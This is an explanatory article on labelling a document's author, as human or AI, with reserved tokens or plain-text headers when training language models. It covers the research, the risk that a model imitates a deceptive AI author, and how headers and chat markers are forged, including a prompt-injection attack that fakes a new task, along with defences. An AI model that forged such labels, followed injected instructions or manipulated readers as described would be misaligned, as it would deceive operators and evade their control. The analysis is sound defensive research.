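# Reserved tokens and plain-text headers as labels for a document's author

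## What are reserved tags and text headers, and why label authors at all?

A language model is a program that continues text. Before training it on a large collection of documents, its developer can label each document with a date, source, quality grade, or author. Authorship conditioning means training a model on documents labelled by type of author, such as "human" or "AI", and then giving it one of those labels during use to get text like that type of author would write.

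A label for a document's author can be a reserved tag or a text header. A reserved tag is a single entry in the model's vocabulary that the developer sets aside and that ordinary text is not meant to produce. Chat software uses such tags to mark who is speaking. A text header is a line of ordinary text at the top of the document, such as a URL, a byline or "Author: human". The two look similar on a screen, but software prepares them differently for the model.

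### Tokens, ids and input vectors

A language model receives text as a sequence of numbers. A program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in the list, the token id. Ordinary tokens are subwords. A common word usually has its own entry, while the tokenizer builds a rare word from fragments. *Tagged Back-Translation* (Caswell, Chelba and Grangier, 2019), a study of machine translation, used a vocabulary of 32,000 subwords. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), a language model with built-in labels, used about 250,000, enough to hold most common words whole.

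Each id has an input vector, a learned list of numbers (1,280 in CTRL) that represents the token when it enters the model. The model adds numbers that encode the token's position, passes the result through its layers and outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Training adjusts the model so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a document x of n tokens, the model's probability for the whole is a product of next-token predictions:

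p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Every factor is also conditioned on a label c, so the model learns p(x | c), the probability of the document given its label.

Take the document "Snow fell overnight." and an imaginary tokenizer with 50,000 ordinary entries, numbered 0 to 49,999. The developer adds entry 50,000 and names it HUMAN_TAG. The name is for the engineers; the model gets only the number. With made-up ids, the two labelled versions look like this:

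| Position | Reserved tag | Text header |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HUMAN_TAG (50000) | "Author" (8121) |
| 2 | "Snow" (20417) | ":" (27) |
| 3 | " fell" (3310) | " human" (1692) |
| 4 | " overnight" (14058) | line break (10) |
| 5 | "." (14) | "Snow" (20417) |
| 6 | | " fell" (3310) |
| 7 | | " overnight" (14058) |
| 8 | | "." (14) |

The document's own tokens are the same in both columns, but the labels' ids differ in where else they occur. Id 1692 appears wherever anyone writes "human", including in anatomy textbooks and film reviews, so its input vector reflects all of that usage. Id 50000 occurs only where the developer put it, so its vector can reflect only the documents that carry it. Anyone can also forge the header by typing it, but no typed text should produce id 50000 as long as the tokenizer never converts typed characters into it.

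### Labels before authorship

Authorship labels grew out of three systems from 2019, the earliest of which, Grover, already had a byline. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a news-writing model built to study machine-made disinformation. The researchers divided every article into domain, date, authors, headline and body, and gave each field its own start and end tokens. In a Grover byline, these special tokens surround ordinary subwords that spell the names. The researchers randomly dropped and regrouped fields in training, so the model could work from partial metadata or fill in what was missing, including a plausible author for a finished article. Metadata also cut perplexity on the article body, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 0.6 to 0.9 points. The author field distinguished one journalist from another, but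 it did not mark whether a person or a machine had written the article.

Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL with a one-token "control code" at the start of every sequence to name its source. Given the opening words "A knife", CTRL wrote a scene of terror under the code Horror and a four-star product review under Reviews. *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*, a 2020 extension of CTRL, allowed codes of several tokens. For part of the web text, Keskar and colleagues also put the page's URL at the top, which is effectively a text header. CTRL learned the structure of URLs well enough to respond to invented ones. Given an invented CNN URL about a president meeting a British prime minister, it wrote about George W. Bush when the date in the URL was 2007, Barack Obama when it was 2014, and Donald Trump when it was 2018. Later developers have trained on quality tags and URLs. In *Metadata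 Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, for example, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put a URL line above each document.

The technique most similar to authorship labeling comes from machine translation. Translated sentence pairs are scarce, so engineers create more by machine-translating real sentences in the target language back into the source language. Earlier researchers had found that scrambling the machine-made sentences improved the final system, and had credited the added variety. Caswell and colleagues suspected that scrambling helped only because it let the model identify the synthetic sentences. They left the sentences intact and put one reserved token in front of each. On English to German, average BLEU (a score for overlap with reference translations) was 33.1 with unmarked synthetic data, 34.7 with scrambling and 34.8 with the tag. When they also scrambled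 the genuine pairs, so that scrambling no longer distinguished synthetic from genuine, the score dropped to 32.1. Adding the tag raised it to 33.5.

Their English to French result is more striking. Unmarked synthetic data lowered the score from 32.8 to 29.2, while the same data with a tag raised it to 34.1, though the researchers ran each set-up only once and suspected a flaw in their set-up. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) later used a separate token for each of three data sources and found signs that the finer distinction helped further. So a model can learn from one token to treat machine-made text differently. But this was easier than it would be with text from the web, because the researchers had made the synthetic sentences themselves, so every tag was correct, and a translation system's habits are far more uniform than those of all the AIs that write on the web.

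### Why the author matters

The case for labeling authors rests on a worry about safety that Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) set out in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They consider a model used as a predictor, which continues text as its likely author would, rather than as an assistant with goals of its own. For a predictor, a prompt is evidence about the circumstances in which the text was written, including who wrote it.

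When an operator, the party that runs the model and decides how text is turned into tokens, asks for work better than any human's, the model may attribute that work to an AI. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, which suggested an exceptional human player in 1990 but a machine by 2022. The same will become true of research papers as AI systems improve, and the growing share of AI text on the internet also makes an AI author more likely.

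Bayes' rule makes the step explicit:

P(AI | x) / P(human | x) = (P(x | AI) / P(x | human)) × (P(AI) / P(human))

As an invented example, suppose that AIs wrote 1% of all documents, and that one human document in a million meets the requested standard, compared with one AI document in a thousand. An AI is then about ten times as likely as a human to have written a document that meets the standard, even though humans wrote 99% of all documents. Keskar and colleagues had already applied this rule to CTRL, ranking sources by how probable each one made a given sentence. Adding a full stop after "Global warming is a lie" was enough to change the ranking.

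It is less certain whether models make the inference about AI authors on their own. Hubinger and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 write an essay on the future of AI, and the essay ended by stating that an AI had written it. When the byline came at the start, the model filled in the name Sophia. This is anecdotal evidence from a model now several generations old, and Hubinger and colleagues caution that fine-tuning might have biased it toward calling itself an AI. When they repeated the test some time later, the outputs had changed.

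If the predictor does make this inference, it imitates an AI whose aims nobody knows. In the worst case, the most likely source of a brilliant alignment paper is a deceptive system that wrote it to manipulate its readers, and an accurate prediction reproduces the manipulation. This argument doesn't require such a system to exist in the training data, only that the model can represent the possibility. The predictor doesn't have to be superhuman either, since a person who tried their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write would also be a bad source of advice.

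A "human" label is meant to block the inference that the author is an AI. It multiplies the odds of an AI author by the share of AI documents that carry the label divided by the share of human documents that do. If nearly all human documents carry it and one AI document in a thousand carries it by mistake, the odds go from 10 to 1 for an AI author to about 100 to 1 against. If a tenth of AI documents carry it, the odds are even. Labelling errors therefore limit the label's effect, and a sufficiently superhuman request will outweigh the label at any fixed error rate. Hubinger and colleagues accept a similar limit for all methods of this kind, because a request for something beyond any conceivable human society practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI author.

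They discuss dates and URLs at length but do not work out a "human" label. They want this metadata chiefly to get a real forecast of a future article instead of a present-day piece that pretends to be one. Their preferred format is another hybrid, with a special opening token followed by the URL and date, inserted at random points in the text. An operator could then supply the opening token alone and see which source the model predicts. They warn that metadata is still only an observation, "one that could be faked or mislabelled", and they want developers to commit to genuine metadata in training. They accept false metadata at use time, so long as none appeared in training. Authorship conditioning depends on this exception, since a "human" label on text that a machine is about to generate is, strictly speaking, false. But false labels are no longer acceptable if the model has learned to predict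 any stream of data that resembles its training set, because the operator's own false labels then become part of what it predicts.

One of their open problems comes close to labelling by author. It asks whether developers could find model outputs in the training data, tag them with metadata, and use the tags to tell when a model is trying to predict another model. They also consider removing AI-written text from the training data, and their objections to that apply to labels too. One objection is that some AI text will get through, and another is that nobody can yet control what general rule a model draws from the way its data was collected. The hardest objection to answer is that a malign superintelligence could persuade people to write what it wants, because a truthful "human" label on their work would then offer no protection.

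*A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* makes the opposite choice of author and recommends locking the model into the AI role at use time. The training set would be wholly synthetic, and its AI characters would always act for the good of humanity and always speak inside AI tags. The essay argues that real humans are often selfish, so a faithful imitation of one is not a safe basis for a system much more capable than people. The AI label is reassuring only because the developer would control every example inside the tags, which is not true of AI text gathered from the web.

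### Who can place a label, and on which text

Five parties can put a label in front of a model. The operator can insert any token id directly. A user normally sends characters, which the operator's software converts to token ids. Whoever writes an injected document, which is outside text such as a web page that ends up in the model's context, also supplies characters, and may be hostile without ever having dealt with the operator. Anyone who holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can run it with their own software and bypass any safeguards in the original operator's tokenizer. Finally, the model can add a label itself, because every token it generates becomes part of its input. Grover's makers had it generate bylines, but another model might generate one without being instructed to.

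Forging a label means getting the model to treat a label as genuine when the operator did not place it. The damage depends on which text the label covers. Suppose an operator wants a review of an article downloaded from the web. One label identifies who wrote the article, and a separate label, placed where the review will begin, identifies whose writing the model is to predict.

If an AI wrote the article but it carries a forged "human" label, the predictor may give the AI's claims the weight of a person's testimony, or take superhuman work as a sign of what people can do. The review should still read as if a human wrote it, though perhaps a deceived one. A forged "AI" label on the review is worse, because the model then imitates an AI while the operator thinks it is predicting a person. In a scheme that relies on the model playing a well-behaved AI, the dangerous forgery would be a "human"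 label, because it would let the model imitate human deceit and selfishness.

The model infers the boundary between article and review only from tokens, so a label planted partway through the article could make everything after it, including the review, look like the work of a new author. Even a label that appears only in the input can change the output. In tagged back-translation, the token was attached to the source sentence. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) reports that translations got worse when Caswell and colleagues added the token to the sentences to be translated at use time.

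## How does a language model learn to use an authorship label?

A model learns to use a label through the same next-token training that teaches it everything else. The quantity to maximise is the logarithm of p(x | c), the document's probability given its label:

log p(x | c) = log p(x₁ | c) + log p(x₂ | c, x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Engineers usually reverse the sign and call the result the loss, which training makes as small as it can.

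The model learns what the label means from the documents that follow it, since nothing in the formula defines it. When the model predicts the first word of a document, the label is almost the only information it has. If human and AI documents tend to open differently, a small change to the label's input vector, or to the weights that process it, improves the prediction, and training makes that change. Over millions of documents, these changes teach the model to distinguish the two kinds of author. With a reserved tag, much of the distinction can be stored in the tag's own vector. A text header shares its vectors with ordinary text, so more of the learning has to happen in weights that recognise the whole line.

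Training strengthens a label's effect only where the label improves predictions beyond what the earlier text already allows. The label helps most in the opening sentences. After a thousand words in an unmistakable style, it adds little, so training does little to strengthen its effect there.

### Whether to train on the label itself

The developer must also decide whether the model should learn to predict the label. The probability of the whole sequence splits into two parts:

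log p(c, x) = log p(c) + log p(x | c)

If the loss covers the label, the model learns to predict both the label and the text that follows it, including how common each label is. For "Snow fell overnight.", the five-token example from the previous section, a reserved tag adds one prediction to the loss and the header "Author: human" adds four. If the developer masks the label, the model still reads it, but its predictions of the label don't count toward the loss. The model can still learn what the label implies about the text, because errors on the text adjust the label's input vector.

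Developers have both included the label in the training loss and left it out. Gao and colleagues left their URL headers out because training on them slightly hurt later performance in preliminary tests. In *Step 3.5 Flash*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a 196-billion-parameter model whose training examples each started with a readable line giving the type of content, language, domain and source. The loss covered both this line and the text for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, then only the text. Huang, Li and colleagues hypothesized that the model had by then learned to use the line, so further training on it would be wasted effort.

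One reason to keep the authorship label in the loss is that the model then learns to predict it. Operators can read the probability the model assigns to an AI author before it generates any text, which is close to the warning sign that Hubinger and colleagues hoped to get from tagging model outputs. But the model may also generate labels unprompted, so operators have to block them.

The label can also go at the end of the document. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared both positions, masking labels that came before the document and training on labels that came after it. Training on a label at the end teaches the model p(c | x), the probability of the label given the text, so the model learns to recognise an author. The label can't steer the text, because the text comes before it. Authorship conditioning therefore needs the label first.

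### The reserved-tag recipe

The best-known method for training with reserved tags comes from work on text quality. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) wanted a model to learn from bad text without imitating it. They added two tokens to the vocabulary, one for good text and one for bad, and put the matching token before every sentence of prose or line of code. They trained the model to predict these tokens as well as the text.

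An automatic scorer chose the tag. For toxicity, a classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic, and the sentence got the good token if the estimate was at most 0.00056. (The paper defines its score as minus this probability but prints the threshold without the minus sign.) In two other experiments, on personal information and on the style rules for Python code, the threshold was zero, so a sentence or line got the bad token if the scorer detected a single violation. A classifier that sorted documents into human and AI would also need a cut-off, which would affect how many AI documents were labeled human and how many human documents were labeled AI.

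The models were small even for 2023, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of training text. The researchers generated text by giving the model the good token and letting it continue. Over 4,096 samples, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, about a thirteenth of the 0.0141 for a model trained on the same data without tags. The tagged model also did slightly better on a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

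Discarding the bad documents also worked well, and on Python style it gave cleaner output than the tags did. But on personal information and Python style, it reduced general ability more than any other method in the comparison. This matters when choosing between labelling AI text and removing it, because a label lets the model keep learning from documents that the operator doesn't want it to imitate.

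Korbak and colleagues then used another language model to search for prompts that would provoke bad output, and placed the good token before each hostile prompt. After ten rounds, the tagged models still scored up to ten times better than the ordinary ones on toxicity and personal information, but their scores kept getting worse from round to round, with no sign of levelling off. The tag made bad output less likely, but the text after it could still provoke some.

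Timing also mattered. The researchers took ordinary models that had completed half or nine-tenths of their training and added the tags for the rest. On personal information, the score was 0.0013 with tags from the start, 0.0018 with tags in the second half and 0.0023 with tags in the last tenth. Under hostile prompting, a model with tags from the start took ten rounds to reach the score that a model with late tags had after one round.

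If a model trains with a tag from the beginning, the tag's vector can start at random, like every other token's. In a model that is already trained, a random vector could be unlike anything the later layers have processed. Korbak and colleagues therefore started each new tag at the average of all existing input vectors, plus a little random noise so that the two tags were not identical. Output quality and general ability still dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens. A developer who adds author tags to a finished model should expect a similar dip, and the tags will probably have a weaker effect than if they had been present from the start.

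Toxicity is an easier case than authorship in one respect, because it is visible in the text, while an author label has to carry information that the text may not show. The scorer judged the same text that the model learned from, so the tags nearly always matched the text. The researchers also found that putting a tag before every sentence worked substantially better than using one tag per document. A developer could repeat an author tag in the same way, but the experiment did not separate the benefit of repeating the tag from the benefit of scoring each sentence individually.

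### The text-header recipe

Gao and colleagues used a plain-text template: the word "URL", a colon, the site's domain name (such as en.wikipedia.org), a blank line and then the document. They included this header for the first 90% of training. For the last 10%, they removed it and continued on fresh documents, without resetting the learning rate or anything else in the training procedure.

The final stage was there because a model that always sees a header does badly without one. They tested this on a model with 1.6 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of training text. The scores are averages over ten question-answering tasks, with five solved examples in each prompt and no header:

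| Training text | Ten-task average |
|---|---|
| No headers | 55.7 |
| Headers throughout | 50.3 |
| 90% with headers, 10% without, mixed together | 56.4 |
| 90% with headers, then 10% without | 56.7 |

The loss from permanent headers varied widely between tests. Accuracy fell from 64.8 to 37.2 on a test of common-sense questions and from 42.7 to 28.8 on a set of hard science questions. It fell by less than two points on a test of everyday physical reasoning and rose by almost six on a test of truthfulness. The model plainly still had much of its knowledge, but it lacked practice at predicting text without a header that named the source.

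With the header-free final stage, the model matched an ordinary one that had trained on 240 billion tokens. Extending that stage to 20% of training gave 56.8, and 30% gave 56.2. Gao and colleagues ran each set-up once. To estimate the noise, they ran the last tenth of an ordinary model's training three times, on different data, and got averages within 0.2 points of each other. This estimate leaves out variation from earlier in training, so the 0.3-point difference between mixing and a separate final stage is weak evidence, but the drop to 50.3 is far too large to be noise.

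Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tried to repeat the result with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and could not. Their model with a header-free final stage scored 46.7 on nine tasks, the same as with ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data, models and test software may explain the failure. When they instead spread the unlabelled tenth evenly through training, the model scored 47.8 with full URLs. The case for including some unlabelled text is therefore strong, but nobody has settled where in training it should go.

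The amount of untagged text needed also varies. Korbak and colleagues left only a random 1% of sentences untagged. This brought the model's predictions slightly closer to those of GPT-3, the larger model they used to measure general ability, with a negligible increase in unwanted output. They explained that ordinary text contains no tags, so it is unfamiliar to a model trained only on tagged text.

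An operator who always supplies an author label may seem to have no need for any of this. But a developer will have documents whose author is unknown, and leaving those unlabelled is better than guessing. Unlabelled training also gives the operator a way to strengthen a label. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi ran their model with and without the label and exaggerated the difference between the two sets of scores:

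score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

At γ = 1 the model uses the label as usual, and above 1 the label has more influence. They mostly used 1.5. The method only makes sense if the model's unlabelled predictions are sound. They also warn that the resulting probabilities no longer represent the model's real uncertainty, which is a serious drawback because a predictor's value depends on probabilities that do.

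The model still remembers what it learned about headers after the header-free stage. When Gao and colleagues began each prompt with a URL suited to the task, the average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, though most of the URLs were invented.

An author label is unlikely to speed up training the way URLs did in these experiments. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues found that only finely graded labels had that effect. With a three-level quality score, the nine-task average was 46.6, compared with 46.7 for ordinary training. With at least ten times as many levels, the same score raised the average to 47.3. They also note that the end of a URL often summarises the page, so the model can predict some of the text by copying. An author label has only two values, "human" and "AI", and reveals none of the document's words. Labels that don't speed up training can still steer a model's output well, as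 topic and format labels did in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*.

### What labels can cost on short prompts

A model that has relied on labels may get less practice at inferring the same information without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with artificial languages in which each label had an exactly known meaning.

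The researchers built sentences in five steps. At each step, a grammar rule expanded every symbol into two or three new ones. Each step had two alternative sets of rules, which gave 32 possible grammars. A label indicated which set was used at one step, so a sentence could have up to five labels. In training, half of the sentences had labels and half had blanks in their place, and the loss covered only the sentence. The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabelled sentence and checked whether it could finish the sentence grammatically.

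| Labels per labelled sentence | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

With three or five labels in training, the models failed almost completely on five-token prompts. With longer prompts they caught up with the model that had never seen a label, and some did slightly better. To find out why, Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the choice of grammar from the models' internal activations. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five labels. By 50 to 100 tokens, their accuracy on these models had largely caught up with their accuracy on the unlabelled model.

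Their explanation divides the task in two. To continue a prompt x with some text y when the label j is missing, a model in effect has to consider each possible label and weigh it by its probability:

p(y | x) = Σⱼ p(y | x, j) × p(j | x)

Labelled training gives the model a lot of practice at the first factor, continuing the text when the label is known, but much less at the second, inferring the label from the text. The model's weakness at inference matters more when the prompt is short, because a long prompt makes the label easy to infer and lets the model use its practice at the first factor.

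Average loss, the usual measure of training progress, was practically the same on unlabelled text for all four models, even at the fifth token. A developer who watched only the loss would not have known that one model completed 81% of short prompts correctly and another completed none. Unlabelled text made up half of the training set but did not prevent the problem.

A human/AI label is most like the single label in this experiment, which did almost no harm. The danger would be greater if the developer also labelled date, site, topic and quality. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi saw no collapse with real text. They found that URL labels helped when prompts contained five solved examples and made no noticeable difference when they contained none. If the operator supplies the author label for the text to be generated, the model doesn't have to infer it. Its weakness at inferring labels matters for text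 that arrives without one, such as a short injected document.

Models can infer who wrote a text if it is long enough. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues gave their models up to 100 tokens from each of 2,157 Guardian articles by 13 writers and trained classifiers on the models' activations. In the later layers, the classifiers identified the right writer every time, although they may have relied partly on topic, since columnists tend to stick to their subjects. A model may therefore use other evidence of authorship instead of a label.

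### A label as evidence

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats fitting a model to people's preferences as Bayesian inference, with the trained model as the prior and information about what people want as the evidence. In this framework, an author label is also evidence, and its weight should depend on how often such labels were correct in training.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans wrote 70% of all documents. Only the trainer inserts the "human" tag, and 99% of the documents that carry it are by humans. When the tag is present, a model should raise its probability of a human author from 70% to 99%.

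Now suppose that the trainer uses a text header and is just as accurate with it. The header also turns up on its own, though, in web pages that the trainer never labelled. The trainer placed it in 60% of its appearances. The other 40% are uninformative, so humans wrote the usual 70% of those documents. Overall the header is right

0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.874

of the time, or about 6.9 to 1.

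The model then reads text that a machine is 20 times as likely to produce as a person is. Bayes' rule divides the odds of a human author by 20. With the tag, the odds fall from 99:1 to about 5:1, a probability of 83%. With the header, they fall to about 0.35:1, a probability of 26%, so a machine becomes the more likely author despite the label. The table also covers a header that is almost never used naturally and text with no label.

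| Label | Right in training | Odds of a human author | Belief after machine-like text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the trainer places it | 99% | 99 to 1 | 83% |
| Trainer places 95% of appearances | 97.6% | 40 to 1 | 67% |
| Trainer places 60% of appearances | 87.4% | 6.9 to 1 | 26% |
| No label | 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 10% |

The calculation assumes that label and text are independent once the author is known, so machine-written documents mislabeled "human" look no different from other machine-written documents. Labels taken from records of where each document came from might roughly satisfy this. The assumption fails if a classifier assigns labels by reading the text, because its label adds nothing to what the text already shows, and treating the two as independent counts the same evidence twice. A real model also only approximates Bayes' rule, so the percentages show the direction of the effect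 but not its size in any actual system.

Within the example, the tag and the header differ only in who else uses them. Being a single token or looking strange doesn't make the tag work better. A header made of random letters would produce the same 99 to 1 ratio if only the trainer ever wrote it, and Gao and colleagues found that scrambled URLs improved training as much as real ones.

The tokenizer can enforce that exclusive use for a reserved id, but an odd-looking header loses it once someone copies the header. If copies reach the web and then the next training set, the header becomes less reliable, and if the copiers put it only on machine-written text, it can be worse than no label. If 40% of its appearances were on such text, the header would be right 59% of the time, and the belief in the last column would fall to 7%. A copy that first appears when the model is in use is more dangerous,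 because training has ended and the model has learned that the header is right 99 times in 100.

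## Who can forge a plain-text header?

Anyone who can put text in a model's context can forge a plain-text header. If a user types "Author: human", the tokenizer produces the same ids as it does for the operator's header. The model's predictions depend only on the ids it receives, so it responds to both headers in the same way when the surrounding text is also the same. Training cannot change this, because the two inputs are identical.

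Forging a plain-text header therefore takes the same steps as using one. Gao and colleagues steered their model with made-up URLs, and a stranger could have typed the same URLs with the same effect.

### What position can tell the model

A user whose text goes to the model unchanged can forge a header perfectly, because they control the first line, where headers appeared in training.

The operator can prevent users from writing on the first line by putting its own header there and the user's text below it. The header's position then becomes evidence of who placed it. In the previous section's example, the trainer placed the header in 60% of its appearances. Suppose those were all on the first line and the rest were further down. A model that had learned this could treat the header as right 99% of the time on the first line and as uninformative further down, where the probability of a human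 author would stay at 70%.

In real training data, developers leave some documents unlabelled, and if one of those opens with a line that resembles a header, the trainer is no longer the only one who writes such lines there. How developers join documents into long training sequences also affects whether a model sees headers partway through its context. Gao and colleagues started each sequence with a new document and stopped the model from attending to earlier documents. Their model therefore never saw text before a header, so a header halfway down the context would be unfamiliar to it. A model that can attend across documents regularly sees headers mid-sequence.

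Chat models are sensitive to the position of text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers on models' internal activations to detect which role a piece of text seemed to have. The score for the "system" role, which is for the operator's instructions at the start of a chat, fell steadily with distance from the start, and inserting system tags further down did not raise it. Chat roles are not authors, but the result suggests that a model can rely on position even where a label is supposed to determine the role.

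A rule that only the first line counts also fails when the operator needs a label later in the text. In the earlier example of a review of a downloaded article, the review's label comes after the article, which may already contain a forged copy. The model could instead follow the most recent header, since the operator's software adds the real one after the article ends. But if the model looks up another web page halfway through the review, that page can contain a more recent forged header.

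Headers also appear in documents for legitimate reasons. A manual for the labelling scheme might print "Author: human" as an example, and a page that collects several articles has a byline above each. These headers use the same tokens as forged ones. The surrounding text can help distinguish the two, for example if the manual introduces the header as an illustration, but a page that reprints an article has no such introduction, and a forger can leave it out too. A model that ignored all headers in the body would be harder to fool, but it would also lose accurate information about who wrote what.

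### How much weight models give to a stated source

A forged header matters only if it influences the model. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, note that Wan and others (2024) studied what evidence convinces models, but not how the source of that evidence affects them. Several experiments have since changed the stated source while keeping the text the same.

Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, used plain-text labels very similar to an author header. They gave three models a question and a set of search results, and asked for an answer with citations. Each result was labelled "[Human]" or "[LLM]", and only one contained the answer. In one version, humans had written all the results, so only the labels varied. Llama 3's citation precision (the share of its citations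 that were correct) was 57.4% when the result with the answer was labelled "Human" and the rest "LLM", and 45.7% when the labels were reversed. GPT-4 was less sensitive, at 69.1% and 65.8%. The answers changed much less than the citations.

The labels had a larger effect on judgements of style. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Judges saw both versions and chose the one that better matched the intended style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's:

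| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's by 13.7. The original labels named Queneau and GPT-4, but plain "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" labels had a similar effect on the models.

One of the styles forbids the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine. The models chose this attempt in 28.9% of runs when it was correctly labelled and in 63.9% when the label said a human had written it. People chose it less often under the false label, in 18.2% of cases compared with 38.7%. Each figure comes from fewer than 40 judgements, but the results suggest that a false label can outweigh a mistake anyone could find by checking the text.

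A stated author can also change what a model expects the text to say. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how much they agreed with 4,800 AI-written statements, each under ten descriptions of the source. Average agreement was above 90% when no source was given. Naming the author as "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, though only by about 6% overall even in the most affected, DeepSeek Reasoner. On one statement in favour of Taiwanese sovereignty, that model's agreement was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% for "a person from China". Its stated reasoning was that a Chinese author should hold the opposite view.

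The source doesn't have to exist. Schuster and colleagues built 7,440 pairs of tables that contradicted each other about a fictional person, place or thing, and attributed them to invented newspapers, government agencies, individuals and social media users. They tested 13 models and measured how much the sources changed the probability of each answer:

preference for A's source = P(answer A | sources shown) − P(answer A | sources hidden)

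All 13 models favoured a table with any stated source over one marked "No source available", and 11 favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. They also tended to favour newspapers with a higher stated circulation and users with more followers, which are figures a forger can make up.

But a forger may not need a source label. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice under the same username, every model favoured it over a government agency's table. The repetition moved the average preference by 30 points.

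In most of these experiments, chat models with no special training on author labels gave a judgement or an answer. The experiments show that a false label on a document can change how a model uses the document, but not whether a forged header would make a predictor write like a different kind of author. That probably depends more on how the developer trained the predictor.

### Why chat systems gave up plain-text turn markers

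Chat developers had to deal with forged headers early on. A language model without chat training may respond to "What is 1+1?" with another question, because it only continues text. Ye and colleagues describe how users avoided this by writing prompts as scripts, with a marker such as "User:" or "Human:" before the question and "Assistant:" where the answer should go. The model then continued the script with an answer.

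Plain-text markers such as "Assistant:" had the same weakness as an author header. A user could type one and write the model's lines, and interviews and plays in the training data used similar markers for other purposes. Later chat systems replaced the words with reserved tokens that the software inserts and users can't control.

*StruQ* (2024) describes a defence against prompt injection, an attack in which outside text contains instructions that the model then follows. Its developers started from a template that put a plain-text heading, such as the word "instruction" or "response" after three hash signs, above each part of the prompt. An attacker who could write only in the data section could copy these headings to make it look as if the model had finished its task and received a new one. Exact copies worked best. The developers replaced the headings with reserved tokens and trained the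 model to follow instructions only in the proper section.

Forging plain-text headers has been compared to a problem in old telephone networks, which carried control signals and voices on the same line. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce the tone that let callers phone for free. Phone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. Plain-text author headers still share a channel with everyone else's text, so an operator who wants to keep them has to protect them another way.

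### Deleting or escaping look-alikes

Software can delete anything that resembles a header from untrusted text before the model receives it. The filter in *StruQ* removes the written forms of its reserved tokens and repeats the search until nothing changes, because deleting one string can join the text on either side into a new reserved string. It also removes double hash signs, because using them in place of one of the reserved tokens sometimes worked. Ordinary documents use double hash signs to mark headings, so the filter also damages harmless text.

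Author headers are harder to filter because a model responds to their meaning as well as their spelling. A program can find every "Author: human", but "Written by a person", a journalist's byline or the same phrase in French can give a model the same information. Haverals and Martin got similar effects from three different wordings. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that many models ranked news outlets similarly whether they were given the name, the web address or a social media account. But GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given its name and in only 53% when given its X handle. A filter that caught all of these forms would also delete genuine bylines.

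Escaping changes a header instead of deleting it, for example by putting a quotation mark in front of it, so a manual could keep its example and a collection of articles its bylines. But the software still has to find the headers. In a programming language, escaping works because a fixed rule determines what an escaped character means. A language model would have to learn the rule from documents in which escaped headers didn't indicate the author, and it might still give them some weight.

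### Marking all untrusted text

The operator's software can mark all text that comes from outside instead of looking for headers. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes two ways to do this, one of which puts a marker at the start and end of the outside text and explains the markers in the operator's instructions. *RAISED* (2026), a study of prompt injection in AI agents, still uses this method for comparison, with angled quotation marks around every tool's output. An attacker who knows the closing marker can copy it into the outside text, so that whatever follows looks as if it came from the operator.

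The other way replaces every space in the outside text with a special marker. A forger gains nothing by copying the marker, because a convincing forgery must not contain it. This protects all the words between the first and last space, though text in a language that seldom uses spaces would get little protection.

A version for Google's Gemini inserts a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of an email. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in phrases that trigger an attack, and the model's summaries kept most of their quality. The developers expected it to work poorly in some languages.

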